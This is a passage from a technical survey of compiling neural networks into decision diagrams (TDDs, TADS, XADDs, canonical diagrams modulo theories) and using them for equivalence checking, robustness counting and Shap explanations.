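| 0, 0 | x₃ |
| 0, 1 | 1 if x₃ and x₄ differ |
| 1, 0 | 1 − x₃ |
| 1, 1 | 1 if x₃ and x₄ are equal |

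A TDD needs four nodes here, but three functions are enough to express all four, because the last equals the first minus the second plus the third. An algebraic TDD stores only a basis like this and the coefficients for combining the bases at different points of the vtree. Many bases would work, so de Colnet and Szeider choose the one in reduced row echelon form, the unique result of Gaussian elimination. Two functions are then equal exactly when their algebraic TDDs for the same vtree are identical.

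The saving can be exponential. For the hidden weighted bit function, a basis never needs more than n + 2 functions, so the network with 3n + 1 neurons has an algebraic TDD of polynomial size. A compiler that processes the network step by step might still produce larger intermediate diagrams.

De Colnet and Szeider proved their core results in Lean and built prototype compilers for both kinds of diagram. Berkholz and Micun mention another TDD program, TiDiDi, which did well in a 2026 competition for counting the solutions of logical formulas. No published work yet appears to compile a neural network into either kind of TDD.

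## Decision diagrams whose tests are linear inequalities

An OBDD tests Boolean variables, so it can describe a network only if every input takes one of two values. The inputs of a ReLU network can be any real numbers, but each neuron divides them into two sets, according to whether the value it receives is positive. A decision diagram for such a network can therefore test linear inequalities, such as x > 1, and have an affine function at each leaf. These diagrams represent ReLU networks exactly, but unlike reduced OBDDs, they are not unique for each function. This is because the answer to one inequality can determine the answer to another, whereas Boolean variables can take any combination of values.

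### From neurons to tests

The conversion distinguishes the same cases as Preto and Finger's algorithm for listing regions, but it turns each distinction into a test. It goes through the neurons layer by layer and tests whether each neuron's input, an affine function, is positive. On the "yes" branch the neuron outputs this function, and on the "no" branch it outputs 0. The affine function that reaches the network's output becomes the leaf.

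For the clipping network S(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1), this gives four paths:

| x > 0? | x > 1? | Leaf | Inputs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | x − (x − 1) = 1 | x > 1 |
| yes | no | x − 0 = x | 0 < x ≤ 1 |
| no | yes | 0 − (x − 1) = 1 − x | none |
| no | no | 0 − 0 = 0 | x ≤ 0 |

The third path is *infeasible*, because no number is both at most 0 and greater than 1. Its leaf, 1 − x, has no effect on the function. Without this path, the diagram for S is

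if x > 0, then (if x > 1, then 1, else x), else 0.

In the deeper network D(x) = max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)), the inner neuron comes first, and its test is 1 − x > 0, or x < 1. If the answer is yes, the outer neuron receives x, so the next test is x > 0. If the answer is no, the outer neuron receives the constant 1, which needs no test. The diagram for D is

if x < 1, then (if x > 0, then x, else 0), else 1.

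Both diagrams compute the same function and have two tests and three leaves, but they are different diagrams because their tests come in opposite orders. They also send the point x = 1 to different leaves. The diagram for S sends it to the leaf x, and the diagram for D sends it to the leaf 1, although both leaves have the value 1 there.

Before any simplification, the program produces a decision tree with one test per neuron on each path. For a network with s neurons, the tree has 2ˢ leaves, one for each conceivable activation pattern. The feasible paths correspond to the patterns that some input produces. The tree therefore contains the same information as a list of activation regions, but an evaluator can find the affine function for an input with at most s tests instead of searching the list.

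### Typed Affine Decision Structures

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* develops this conversion into a calculus of *Typed Affine Decision Structures* (TADS). The construction uses *symbolic execution*, which runs a program on symbols instead of numbers. At each step it keeps track of the unprocessed part of the network, the affine function computed so far, and the conditions the input must satisfy on the current path. It splits at each ReLU as described above, except that it tests whether the neuron's input is at least 0 rather than positive.

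The paper's running example is a continuous version of "exclusive or", a function on the unit square that should be near 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and near 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The simplest solution is |x − y|, which two neurons can compute as max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x). Symbolic execution gives these paths:

| x − y ≥ 0? | y − x ≥ 0? | Leaf | Inputs that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0 | x = y |
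| yes | no | x − y | x > y |
| no | yes | y − x | x < y |
| no | no | 0 | none |

Two reductions shrink the structure. The first merges nodes that compute the same function, which turns the tree into a directed acyclic graph. The implementation finds such nodes heuristically and may miss some. The second removes *vacuous* tests, whose results follow from earlier ones. For example, if x < y, the test y − x ≥ 0 always succeeds, so the program can go straight to the leaf y − x. If several paths share a node, its test may be vacuous on only some of them, and removing every infeasible path may then require copying the node.

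Linear programming can find vacuous tests. A test h(x) ≥ 0 always succeeds on a path if no input satisfies both the earlier conditions and h(x) < 0. The TADS implementation finds these tests with an *SMT solver*, a program that checks whether logical formulas, which may contain linear inequalities, can be satisfied.

The example still has an unnecessary test after both reductions. If x ≥ y, the test y − x ≥ 0 can go either way, so it is not vacuous, but it succeeds only when x = y. The leaf it then leads to is 0, which equals x − y when x = y. Replacing the test with the leaf x − y would therefore leave the function unchanged, but neither reduction does this.

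To subtract one TADS from another, a program attaches a copy of the second to each leaf of the first, then subtracts the affine functions at the new leaves. The result has at most about as many nodes as the product of the two node counts. To compose two TADS, the program attaches copies in the same way and substitutes the affine function at each leaf of the first into the tests of the copy attached there. A program can use composition to build the TADS of a network layer by layer, starting from small structures for single ReLUs and affine maps.

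### Finding where two networks differ

Subtracting one diagram from the other tests whether two networks are equivalent. The networks compute the same function exactly when every feasible path of the difference leads to a leaf that is zero for every input that follows the path. Such a leaf need not be the zero function, as the clipping networks show. Their pruned diagrams have three paths each, so the difference has nine, of which four are feasible. The paths for x ≤ 0, 0 < x < 1 and x > 1 lead to the leaves 0 − 0, x − x and 1 − 1. Only x = 1 follows the fourth path, and its leaf, x − 1, is zero there. A program that only checked whether the coefficients at each leaf were zero would wrongly report a difference.

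If two networks do differ, the remaining leaves show where and by how much. To ignore small differences, a program can compute

max(0, f − g − ε) + max(0, g − f − ε)

with TADS operations, which is zero exactly where the outputs differ by at most ε.

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* demonstrates this on two networks trained to compute exclusive or. They had the same architecture but different training settings. The architecture was much larger than the two-neuron solution because training failed on all substantially smaller ones. The TADS of their difference was about twice the size of either network's own, although it could have grown quadratically in the worst case. Both networks came close to the values the task specifies at the four corners of the square, and their outputs differed most near the centre. With ε = 0.3, only eight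 regions remained, all near the centre.

To compare the networks as classifiers, the paper composed each TADS with a step function that returns 1 if the output is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network cannot compute this step because its function is continuous, but a TADS can represent it because its leaves need not have equal values where their regions meet. The two classifiers agreed in the centre, where the networks' outputs differed most, and disagreed mainly along the boundaries between the classes. The same subtraction can also compare a trained network with a specification written by hand, such as "return 1 if |x − y| ≥ 0.5".

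These operations take time quadratic in the number of paths, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. According to the paper, a TADS may be exponentially larger than its network, and SMT-based verifiers currently scale better. Sharing nodes probably doesn't help much when the leaves are affine functions, because two paths through a trained network rarely end in exactly the same function. It should help more for classifiers, where many paths end in the same class.

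### Two obstacles to uniqueness

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* calls a canonical form for these diagrams unrealistic, partly because the tests depend on each other. The proof that reduced OBDDs are unique relies on every combination of variable values being a possible input. With linear inequalities, some combinations of test results are impossible, and two diagrams can treat those differently while computing the same function.

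The other reason is the order of the tests. An OBDD is unique only for a fixed variable order, which a circuit can have because its list of variables is fixed. In a network, however, the test for a neuron in a later layer depends on which earlier neurons are on. If the first layer has ten neurons, a single neuron in the second layer can produce 1,024 tests, one for each on/off pattern of the first layer. In a trained network, these tests almost never coincide. Each path of the TADS contains just one of them, but the paper argues that putting all tests into one order would typically make the diagram's size doubly exponential in the number of neurons.

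Whether this happens depends on the order of the tests. An order that follows the layers does not enlarge the diagram of a single network, because each path already tests the neurons in that order. A canonical form, however, needs an order that does not depend on the network, and such an order may place many second-layer tests before the first-layer ones. The diagram might then branch on the outcomes of all 1,024 tests, which have 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 1.8·10³⁰⁸) combinations.

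Most of these combinations are infeasible. All 1,024 tests depend only on the ten affine functions that the first layer receives, so they behave like 1,024 hyperplanes in ten-dimensional space, which form at most about 3.4·10²³ cells. Removing infeasible paths therefore avoids doubly exponential growth, but the result could still be far larger than the original tree, which has at most 2,048 leaves for these eleven neurons.

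### Ordered diagrams with linear tests

Researchers in automated planning had already tried ordered diagrams with inequalities. *Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Discrete and Continuous State MDPs* (Sanner, Delgado and de Barros, 2012) introduced the *extended algebraic decision diagram* (XADD) to represent the value of each state in a planning problem, such as planning for a Mars rover with limited time and energy. An algebraic decision diagram is an OBDD whose leaves can hold numbers other than 0 and 1. An XADD also allows inequalities as tests and functions as leaves.

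The tests in an XADD must follow a fixed order, so an operation that adds a test may force the program to reorder the diagram. For example, taking the maximum of the leaves x and 1 − x requires the new test x > 1 − x, which may belong higher in the diagram. Compiling a network into an XADD would raise this problem repeatedly, since every ReLU is a maximum.

If all tests are linear, the program can use linear programming to remove unreachable nodes. In a rover problem with three photo targets, time and diagram size appeared to grow linearly with the number of planning steps when the program did this, and faster when it did not. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect for a generalisation of XADDs. In one example, a loop that counts heads and tails, an SMT solver reduced the diagram for 40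 rounds from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

An XADD can shrink further if some error is acceptable. In *Bounded Approximate Symbolic Dynamic Programming for Hybrid MDPs*, Vianna, Sanner and de Barros (2013) merge pairs of leaves. For each pair, they use linear programming to find the affine function that minimizes the largest error over the two leaves' regions, and they accept the merger if the accumulated error stays within a given bound. This made planning about ten times faster or more, with a small error. Applied to a network's diagram, the same procedure would give a smaller diagram whose function is ε-equivalent to the network's.

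Sanner and colleagues write that they can put leaves and decision nodes into a "unique, canonical form" if all the functions involved are polynomials. This form applies to individual nodes and ensures, for instance, that 2x > 2 and x > 1 count as the same test. Equal functions can still have different diagrams, and Basgöze and colleagues give an example. One of their two diagrams has paths that no input can take, such as a path requiring a < 1, b < 1 and a + 1 ≤ b for non-negative integers a and b. In this example, removing the infeasible paths turns that diagram into the other.

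Removing infeasible paths is not always enough, even if both diagrams use the same order. An example comes from Michelutti, Masina and colleagues (2024), in *Canonical Decision Diagrams Modulo Theories*. Take the tests x ≤ y, x ≤ z and y ≤ z in this order, and the formula "x ≤ y if and only if y ≤ z". Its diagram needs only the first and third tests. Now add the condition "if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z", which is always true and so does not change the meaning. The diagrams are

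if x ≤ y, then (if y ≤ z, then 1, else 0), else (if y ≤ z, then 0, else 1),

if x ≤ y, then (if x ≤ z, then (if y ≤ z, then 1, else 0), else 0), else (if y ≤ z, then 0, else 1).

Every path in both diagrams is feasible, and neither OBDD reduction rule applies. Michelutti and colleagues present the two diagrams as a counterexample for two older types of diagram, difference decision diagrams and linear decision diagrams (LDDs). The two example diagrams are also ordered XADDs without unreachable nodes, so the counterexample applies to XADDs.

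A more serious weakness of LDDs is that the LDD for an unsatisfiable formula does not always reduce to the leaf 0. For example, the conditions x − z ≤ −3, y − x ≤ 2 and z − y ≤ −1 cannot all hold, since adding them gives 0 ≤ −2, but the LDD for their conjunction does not reduce to 0.

### Restoring uniqueness with lemmas

Michelutti and colleagues obtain unique diagrams by giving all the impossible combinations the value 0. Their method has four steps:

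1. Replace each atom in the formula, such as x ≤ 0, by a Boolean variable.
2. Run an SMT solver that enumerates every possible combination of truth values that makes the formula true. To exclude impossible combinations, the solver produces *lemmas*, which are statements about the atoms that hold for all real numbers.
3. Discard the combinations, but add the lemmas to the formula with "and".
4. Compile the result into an OBDD or SDD, and put the atoms back in place of the Boolean variables.

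Their main example is the formula (x ≤ 0) or (x = 1). An equivalent formula is "exactly one of x ≤ 0 and x = 1 holds". The two formulas differ only for a combination that no number satisfies:

| x ≤ 0 | x = 1 | Possible? | "or" | "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | no | true | false |
| true | false | yes | true | true |
| false | true | yes | true | true |
| false | false | yes | false | false |

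An ordinary OBDD compiler treats x ≤ 0 and x = 1 as independent variables, so it produces different diagrams for the two columns on the right. For the first formula, the SMT solver finds the lemma "not (x ≤ 0) or not (x = 1)". Adding this lemma turns "or" into "exactly one", and both formulas then have the same OBDD.

The same argument works in general. Each input makes some atoms true and the others false, and a combination of truth values is possible if some input produces it. Two formulas over the same atoms are therefore equivalent exactly when they are true for the same possible combinations. Adding the lemmas to both formulas makes them false for every impossible combination, so equivalent formulas become the same Boolean function and have the same reduced OBDD. The argument holds for any canonical Boolean diagram, including compressed and trimmed SDDs with a fixed vtree.

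The canonical diagram is not always the smallest. In the example, the OBDD for "or" has two nodes and no infeasible paths, while the canonical OBDD for "exactly one" has three nodes. The extra node tests x = 1 after x ≤ 0 has been found true.

A similar distinction applies to other representations built from atoms. *Continuous Optimization for Satisfiability Modulo Theories on Linear Real Arithmetic* (Cen, Ebler and Fong, 2026) states that each constraint can be written in exactly one way as a polynomial in the truth values of its variables and atoms, with −1 for true and 1 for false. If a and b are the truth values of x ≤ 0 and x = 1, the "or" formula gives (a + b + ab − 1)/2 and the "exactly one" formula gives ab. These polynomials differ, but they agree for every real x because x ≤ 0 and x = 1 are never both true. The expansion is therefore unique if the atoms are treated as independent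 variables, but not if they are treated as conditions on x.

The solver may introduce new atoms. It might split x = 1 into x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 1, and return five lemmas instead of one. Three of them encode that x = 1 holds exactly when both new atoms do, and the other two relate the new atoms to x ≤ 0. The compiler then has to eliminate the variables for the new atoms, which gives the same three-node diagram as before. Leaving them in would make the diagram larger and dependent on the solver's choices.

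The method uses lemmas because they are usually much more compact than a list of all the enumerated combinations joined with "or". With 20 atoms, a single lemma about two of them can rule out up to 2¹⁸ (262,144) combinations.

Michelutti and colleagues tested the method on synthetic problems modelled on *weighted model integration*, a technique that calculates probabilities by integrating over regions defined by inequalities. They allowed an hour for enumeration and another hour for compilation. Of 250 problems in linear arithmetic, 79 timed out with OBDDs and 111 with SDDs. Of 200 problems whose inequalities had at most two variables, 22 timed out with OBDDs and 81 with SDDs, while an existing LDD program finished all 200.

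The new method was generally slower than the alternatives but produced smaller diagrams, especially with SDDs. None of the alternatives removed all infeasible paths, so the comparison doesn't show that canonical diagrams are smaller than well-pruned ones. The authors call the evaluation preliminary and say the two main bottlenecks are the initial enumeration and eliminating extra atoms.

### Dependence on the list of atoms

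The diagrams are unique only for a fixed list of atoms. To compare two formulas with different atoms, a program has to compile both over the combined list. Michelutti and colleagues give the example

(x = 0) and (y = 1),

(x = 0) and (y = x + 1).

The two formulas are equivalent, but each contains an atom that the other lacks. Over the combined list of atoms, the solver finds that y = x + 1 follows from the first formula and y = 1 from the second. Both formulas therefore have the same diagram as "(x = 0) and (y = 1) and (y = x + 1)".

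Adding atoms to the list can change a formula's diagram even if the formula doesn't contain them. Over the single atom x ≤ 0, the diagram for the formula x ≤ 0 has one node. If the list also contains x = 1, the canonical diagram represents "(x ≤ 0) and not (x = 1)" and has two nodes. An OBDD, by contrast, doesn't change when its list gains a variable that the function ignores. With Michelutti and colleagues' method, a stored diagram may become useless when a new network with other tests arrives, because both networks must then be compiled over the larger list.

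One could avoid this by choosing atoms that depend only on the function, such as the hyperplanes containing the walls between its linear regions. For the clipping function, these are x = 0 and x = 1, whichever network computes it. But finding the walls requires most of the work of computing the regions, and once a program has the regions, it can compare the functions without a diagram.

The number of tests is also a problem. In a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons each, the first layer has ten tests. Each second-layer neuron can have a different test for each of the 1,024 activation patterns of the first layer, so there may be 10,250 tests in total. A formula can avoid most of them by using a separate real variable for each neuron's output. However, a canonical form requires eliminating these variables, as it does the extra variables in Boolean encodings of networks, and this would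 bring back many of the tests.

### The clipping networks in canonical form

The method compiles formulas, which are true or false, while a network returns numbers. For top-1 equivalence, one can compile "the network chooses class A", which is already a formula about the input. For functional equivalence, one can add a variable y for the output and compile the formula "y is the network's output at x". The following illustration, which is not from the paper, does this for the clipping pair.

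From their pruned diagrams, the two networks have the formulas

S: (x ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (0 < x ≤ 1 and y = x) or (x > 1 and y = 1),

D is the formula (x ≤ 0 and x < 1 and y = 0) or (0 < x < 1 and y = x) or (x ≥ 1 and y = 1).

The combined list has six atoms: x > 0, x > 1, x < 1, y = 0, y = x and y = 1. (The condition x ≤ 0 is the negation of x > 0, and x ≥ 1 is the negation of x < 1.) If the atoms were independent, the formula for S would be true for 36 of the 64 combinations of truth values and the formula for D for 32. Only five of the combinations that satisfy either formula are possible, and they are the same for both:

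| Input | x > 0 | x > 1 | x < 1 | y = 0 | y = x | y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| x = 0 | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0 < x < 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| x = 1 | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| x > 1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

At x = 1, the formula for S requires y = x and the formula for D requires y = 1. One of the lemmas states that if x is neither less than 1 nor greater than 1, and y = x, then y = 1. With all the lemmas added, both formulas have the same OBDD. This OBDD has 15 nodes when it tests the atoms in the order of the table, whereas the pruned diagrams of the two networks had two tests each.

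Michelutti and colleagues do not apply their method to neural networks. Besides weighted model integration, they mention verifying timed systems and software as possible uses. For a network, the solver would have to enumerate every possible combination of answers to the tests of both networks, including those in later layers. Since almost a third of the 250 arithmetic problems timed out with OBDDs, the current method is probably practical only for very small networks.

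## What a compiled network lets a verifier compute

Compiling a network into a decision diagram can take hours, so it is worthwhile only if the diagram makes later questions much faster to answer. It often does for networks with Boolean inputs. A network outputs 1 for some input exactly when its reduced OBDD is not the single leaf 0, and testing whether two networks are equivalent only requires checking whether their diagrams are identical. Counting the inputs with output 1 is #P-hard from the weights alone, but takes a single pass over the diagram.

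### Counting inputs and finding the smallest flip

Let p(v) be the share of inputs that lead from node v to leaf 1. The leaves have p = 0 and p = 1. Half of all inputs take each edge of a node, so a node v with children v₀ and v₁ has

p(v) = ½·p(v₀) + ½·p(v₁).

If p(root) is the share of input assignments for which the network outputs 1, then a network with n binary inputs outputs 1 for 2ⁿ·p(root) assignments. Variables that a path skips need no special treatment, because they don't change the shares.

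A similar recursion, which Shi and colleagues take from earlier work, finds the smallest change that flips a decision. Start from an input with output 1, and let r(v) be the fewest flips that lead from v to leaf 0. Then r is 0 at leaf 0 and infinite at leaf 1, and at any other node

r(v) = min(r(child the input follows), 1 + r(other child)).

The table shows both recursions on the majority neuron x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2, whose OBDD has four nodes. The values in the last column are for the input (1, 1, 1).

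| Function at the node | 0-child | 1-child | p | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃ | leaf 0 | leaf 1 | ½ | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | leaf 0 | x₃ | ¼ | 1 |
| x₂ or x₃ | x₃ | leaf 1 | ¾ | 2 |
| Majority | x₂ and x₃ | x₂ or x₃ | ½ | 2 |

The neuron therefore outputs 1 for 8·½ = 4 inputs, and changing its output at (1, 1, 1) requires flipping two bits. If the bits are independent but not evenly distributed, their probabilities replace the factors ½. For example, if each bit is 1 with probability 0.9, the neuron outputs 1 with probability 0.972.

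The same pass can measure how far two networks are from equivalent. A program combines their OBDDs into a single OBDD that outputs 1 when the networks differ, then counts the inputs on which it outputs 1. The size of the combined OBDD is at most about the product of the two original sizes. For example, the majority neuron and the function x₁ differ on a quarter of all inputs, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

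Of these queries, only the test for identical diagrams relies on the canonical form. Counting works on any circuit in which the inputs of each "and" gate share no variables and at most one input of each "or" gate is true at a time. A program can then find the fraction of assignments that make each gate true by multiplying the fractions for its inputs at an "and" gate and adding them at an "or" gate. SDDs have both properties, as do many smaller circuits that are not canonical.

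### Two digit classifiers with different robustness

Shi and colleagues call the smallest number of input flips that changes a decision its *robustness*. For a Boolean formula, deciding whether a decision survives every change of up to k inputs is coNP-complete, and averaging robustness over all inputs is harder. Their algorithm for the average starts with the set h₁ of inputs with output 1. It then keeps only the inputs that stay in the set after any single flip, which gives h₂, and repeats until the set is empty. The set hₖ contains the inputs with robustness at least k, so counting the members of each set gives the whole distribution. For the majority neuron, the sets have 4, 1 and 0 members. Each step conjoins many diagrams, which can take exponential time overall even when the first diagram is small.

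They applied this to their two networks, which distinguish ones from twos in 16 × 16 pixel images and differ only in the random starting point of training.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | 98.18% | 96.93% |
| Average robustness, all 2²⁵⁶ images | 11.77 | 3.62 |
| Highest robustness of any image | 27 | 13 |
| Average robustness, test images | 4.47 | 2.61 |

The accuracies differ by 1.25 percentage points, while the average robustness over all images differs by a factor of three. The robustness gap is smaller on the test images, which are the better guide to practice because almost all of the 2²⁵⁶ possible images look like noise. Tang and colleagues reject the average over all images for a similar reason and measure robustness only on a sample. The average robustness of their ten networks for telling zeros from ones also varied widely, from 1.83 to 7.87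 flips.

The diagrams can also show which inputs don't affect a network's output. In the SDD of their network for telling zeros from ones, Shi and colleagues found a block of pixels near the centre that never affected the output. For one image of a zero, they found three white pixels that guaranteed the answer "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels were. When they filled in the rest to resemble a one, the network still classified the image as a zero.

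### Counting misclassified images

Zhang and colleagues argue that any given image almost surely has a misclassified image near it, so knowing how many there are is more useful than knowing whether one exists. Their tool, BDD4BNN, builds OBDDs for each class, which a verifier can use to count the misclassified images near a given image and how many fall into each wrong class.

They compared it with NPAQ, a tool that encodes the network as a SAT formula and estimates the count. With the settings they used, NPAQ's estimate should be within a factor of 1.8 of the true number with a probability of at least 80 percent. The test had 120 problems, from four digit classifiers, ten images and changes of up to two, three or four pixels. BDD4BNN solved all of them, and NPAQ ran out of time on five. Some of the averages over the images were:

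| Inputs | Hidden neurons per layer | Changed pixels, up to | Exact count | BDD4BNN time | NPAQ estimate | NPAQ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 2 | 1,806 | 0.65 s | 875 | 271 s |
| 100 | 100 | 4 | 1,501,691 | 662 s | 1,023,798 | 3,862 s |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 2 | 2,261 | 0.14 s | 1,601 | 188 s |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 4 | 1,829,103 | 45 s | 1,636,070 | 1,862 s |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 2 | 28,736 | 5.5 s | 12,083 | 3,831 s |

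BDD4BNN was 5 to 1,340 times as fast as NPAQ, but for the networks with 100 inputs its advantage shrank quickly as the distance grew. NPAQ's estimate was within the allowed factor in 89 of the 115 problems it solved. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is below 80 percent, but it is only three problems short, which could easily be chance.

The counts include every image that the network does not assign the correct digit. The network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons misclassified six of the ten starting images. The 2,261 errors are 45 percent of the images within two pixels, but many of them lie around those six images.

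A verifier can also enlarge the neighbourhood step by step until the first error appears, reusing the diagrams already built. For eight of the ten images, the network with 784 inputs made no errors when up to six pixels were changed, a neighbourhood of about 319 trillion images each. Checking each of these eight took between 30 seconds and a little over three hours. The network misclassified the unaltered image of a 5, and changing a single pixel could make it misclassify the image of a 1.

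Tang and colleagues used a circuit for the whole network, built from their boosting-based diagrams, to test for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on whether any image within k flips gets the other output. Each test is a satisfiability problem rather than a query on a canonical diagram. Measuring the sample robustness of one network took between 53 minutes and two hours, 15 to 31 percent less time than with circuits from exact OBDDs. With circuits from rounded weights, it took more than ten hours.

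### Explaining single decisions

Darwiche describes a logical kind of explanation, the most general condition on an input's own values that guarantees the decision. A program can compute it from an OBDD in linear time. For the majority neuron at (1, 1, 1), the condition is that at least two of the inputs are 1. Numerical features have to be divided into intervals first, and a condition may combine several intervals. In one of Darwiche's examples, a classifier answers "yes" for a 42-year-old with a body mass index of 28. The explanation is that the person is either at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25.

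*Shap scores* instead give each feature a number. They apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Fix an input e with n features, and let E(s) be the average output over all inputs that agree with e on the set of features s. The score of a feature F is

Σₛ |s|!·(n − |s| − 1)!/n! · [E(s ∪ {F}) − E(s)],

where s runs over all sets that do not contain F. This is the average change when F is revealed, if the features of e are revealed in random order. For the majority neuron at (1, 1, 0), the scores are ⅓, ⅓ and −⅙. They add up to ½, the difference between the output, 1, and the average output, ½.

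A diagram makes each E(s) cheap to compute, but there are exponentially many sets. Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet found a way around this in 2021. The weight in the formula depends only on the size of s, so it is enough to know the sum of E(s) over all sets of each size. Take an OBDD in which every path tests every variable, and let H(v, k) be this sum at node v for sets of size k. If v′ is the child that e follows, then

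H(v, k) = H(v′, k − 1) + ½·H(v₀, k) + ½·H(v₁, k).

The first term covers the sets that contain the variable tested at v, and the other two cover the sets that do not. Computing each feature's score takes two passes, one with the feature fixed at its value in e and one with it fixed at the opposite value. The total time is polynomial in the size of the diagram, and the method extends to SDDs.

Bertossi and León (2023), in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*, tested the method on a binarized network that predicts whether house prices in a Californian neighbourhood are above average. The network had 13 binary inputs and 13 hidden neurons. Translating it into a formula with 2,391 clauses took 1.3 hours, and converting that through an SDD into a circuit with 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Computing all scores for 100 inputs then took 4.2 minutes,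 compared with 7.7 hours when the program could only run the network. At these rates, compiling the network saves time overall after about 17 inputs.

However, the comparison overstates the advantage of compilation. Thirteen binary features have only 8,192 combinations, fewer than the circuit has nodes. A program that averages over one feature at a time could compute every E(s) for a given input from the truth table with about 53,000 additions, which takes a fraction of a second. Compilation should matter for networks that have many more features but whose diagrams stay small, and the experiment did not include such a network.

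The scores also depend on the assumed distribution of inputs. Bertossi and León weighted all input combinations equally, which they note ignores dependencies between features. Five of their inputs encode the location, and exactly one of the five is true for any real neighbourhood, so the averages include 27 impossible combinations of these five inputs out of 32.

### Restricting a diagram with linear tests

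These recursions do not work on diagrams whose tests are linear inequalities. A path to a leaf may be infeasible, so the verifier must solve a linear program to check that some input follows it. The verifier must also compute volumes instead of counting inputs. It can still restrict the diagram to a small region and check which leaves remain.

*The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) checks the robustness of classifiers of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 grey-scale pixels. It considers the cube of all images in which no pixel differs from a given image by more than ε. The program tests the inequalities that define the cube, then follows the network's diagram, and finally compares the ten scores to select a class. Once infeasible paths are removed, the classifier is robust on the cube exactly when every remaining path ends in the correct class.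 Any remaining paths that don't end there describe all the counterexamples.

With 784 inputs, this works only for quite small networks. Nolte and colleagues therefore reduced the number of dimensions by *principal component analysis*, which finds the directions along which the training images vary most. The first k directions, or components, describe each image approximately by k numbers. They considered four variants:

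| What the program checks | What it proves if it finds no counterexample |
|---|---|
| The original network on the whole cube | The original network is robust |
| The original network, moving only along k components | Nothing about the other directions |
| The original network, after reducing each image to k numbers and reconstructing it | The combined network is robust |
| A new network trained on the k numbers | The new network, including the reduction, is robust |

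The last two variants give a guarantee for all 784 pixels, because changing every pixel by at most ε changes each of the k numbers by at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of its component's entries. This sum is at most √784 = 28 for any component, and at most about 20 for the first six. Robustness to changes of up to 0.3 in each of the six numbers therefore implies robustness to changes of up to 0.3/20 = 0.015 in every pixel.

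The experiments used networks with five layers of ten neurons. With two components, the diagram around an image of a nine had 51 nodes, and some of its paths led to wrong classes. One of these paths gave an almost identical image that the network classified as a five. The network may still be robust to pixel changes of 0.015, because such changes may not reach every point within 0.3. With six components, the diagram around an image of a one had about 4,600 nodes.

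Using only a few components lowered accuracy. The unrestricted network classified 91 percent of test images correctly, compared with 46 percent for two components and 74 percent for six. Keeping about a tenth of the 784 dimensions was enough for 90 percent, but if the diagrams kept growing as they did from two components to six, they would be far too large with that many dimensions.

### Compiling only part of a network

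Another approach is to compile small helper networks instead of the main network. *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (Brassart and Simon, January 2026) combines a large yes-or-no classifier with one or more small *approximation networks*. The combined output is the maximum of their outputs, so if any small network answers "yes", the combined answer is "yes". If the OBDD of a small network shows that it ignores gender, anyone it accepts would also be accepted with a different gender, whatever the large network does. Someone whom all the networks reject has no such guarantee.

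The method requires the small networks to be very small. Compiling networks with ten hidden neurons took 0.2 seconds on average for ten inputs, 103 seconds for 20 and 45 minutes for 25. Brassart and Simon tried the combination on four standard data sets. The table gives the share of positive decisions that the small networks cover, and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. (The F1 scores come from runs with three small networks and a slightly different training setting.)

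| Data set | Binary inputs | Covered by one small network | Covered by three | F1, ordinary network | F1, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | 18 | 75% | 87% | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Titanic | 16 | 80% | 95% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Diabetes | 29 | 87% | 97% | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Adult | 113 | 94% | 97% | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The paper describes this as full accuracy, though three of the four scores fell slightly. More seriously, the large network can't correct a mistaken "yes", and a single small network had reported false-positive rates of 15 to 32 percent. The coverage figures also assume that the small networks can be compiled, but the reported compilation times stop at 25 inputs, and two of the data sets have more.

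Partial verification of transformers currently relies on solvers rather than diagrams. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) modifies a GPT-2-sized model by removing its normalization steps and replacing selected attention heads with short programs. A solver then checks one small circuit, which closes quotation marks, on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. The rest of the model and the circuit's behaviour on other prompts remain unverified.

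### Compiling once or asking a solver

Whether to compile depends on the question and how often it comes up. A SAT solver can search directly for one misclassified input, and repeating the search with different distances finds the smallest change that flips the classification. Shi and colleagues consider solvers inherently more scalable for such questions and think compilation is better suited to counting and averaging. In BDD4BNN experiments, building the diagrams took almost all the time, and the remaining analysis usually took less than ten seconds. A second question about the same region therefore takes little extra time, but a question about a different region requires new diagrams.

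Solvers have also become better at counting. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a solver that handles each binarized neuron as a single constraint instead of translating it into many clauses. The paper adds an approximate counter and proofs that a separate program can check. On its robustness benchmarks, these methods gave certified answers for 99 percent of the problems that have no counterexample and 86 percent of the counting problems, compared with 62 and 4 percent for the best earlier methods. Checking the proofs also exposed a bug in the solver. The paper reports that an earlier solver with similar constraints, but without proofs, could handle networks with thousands of neurons.

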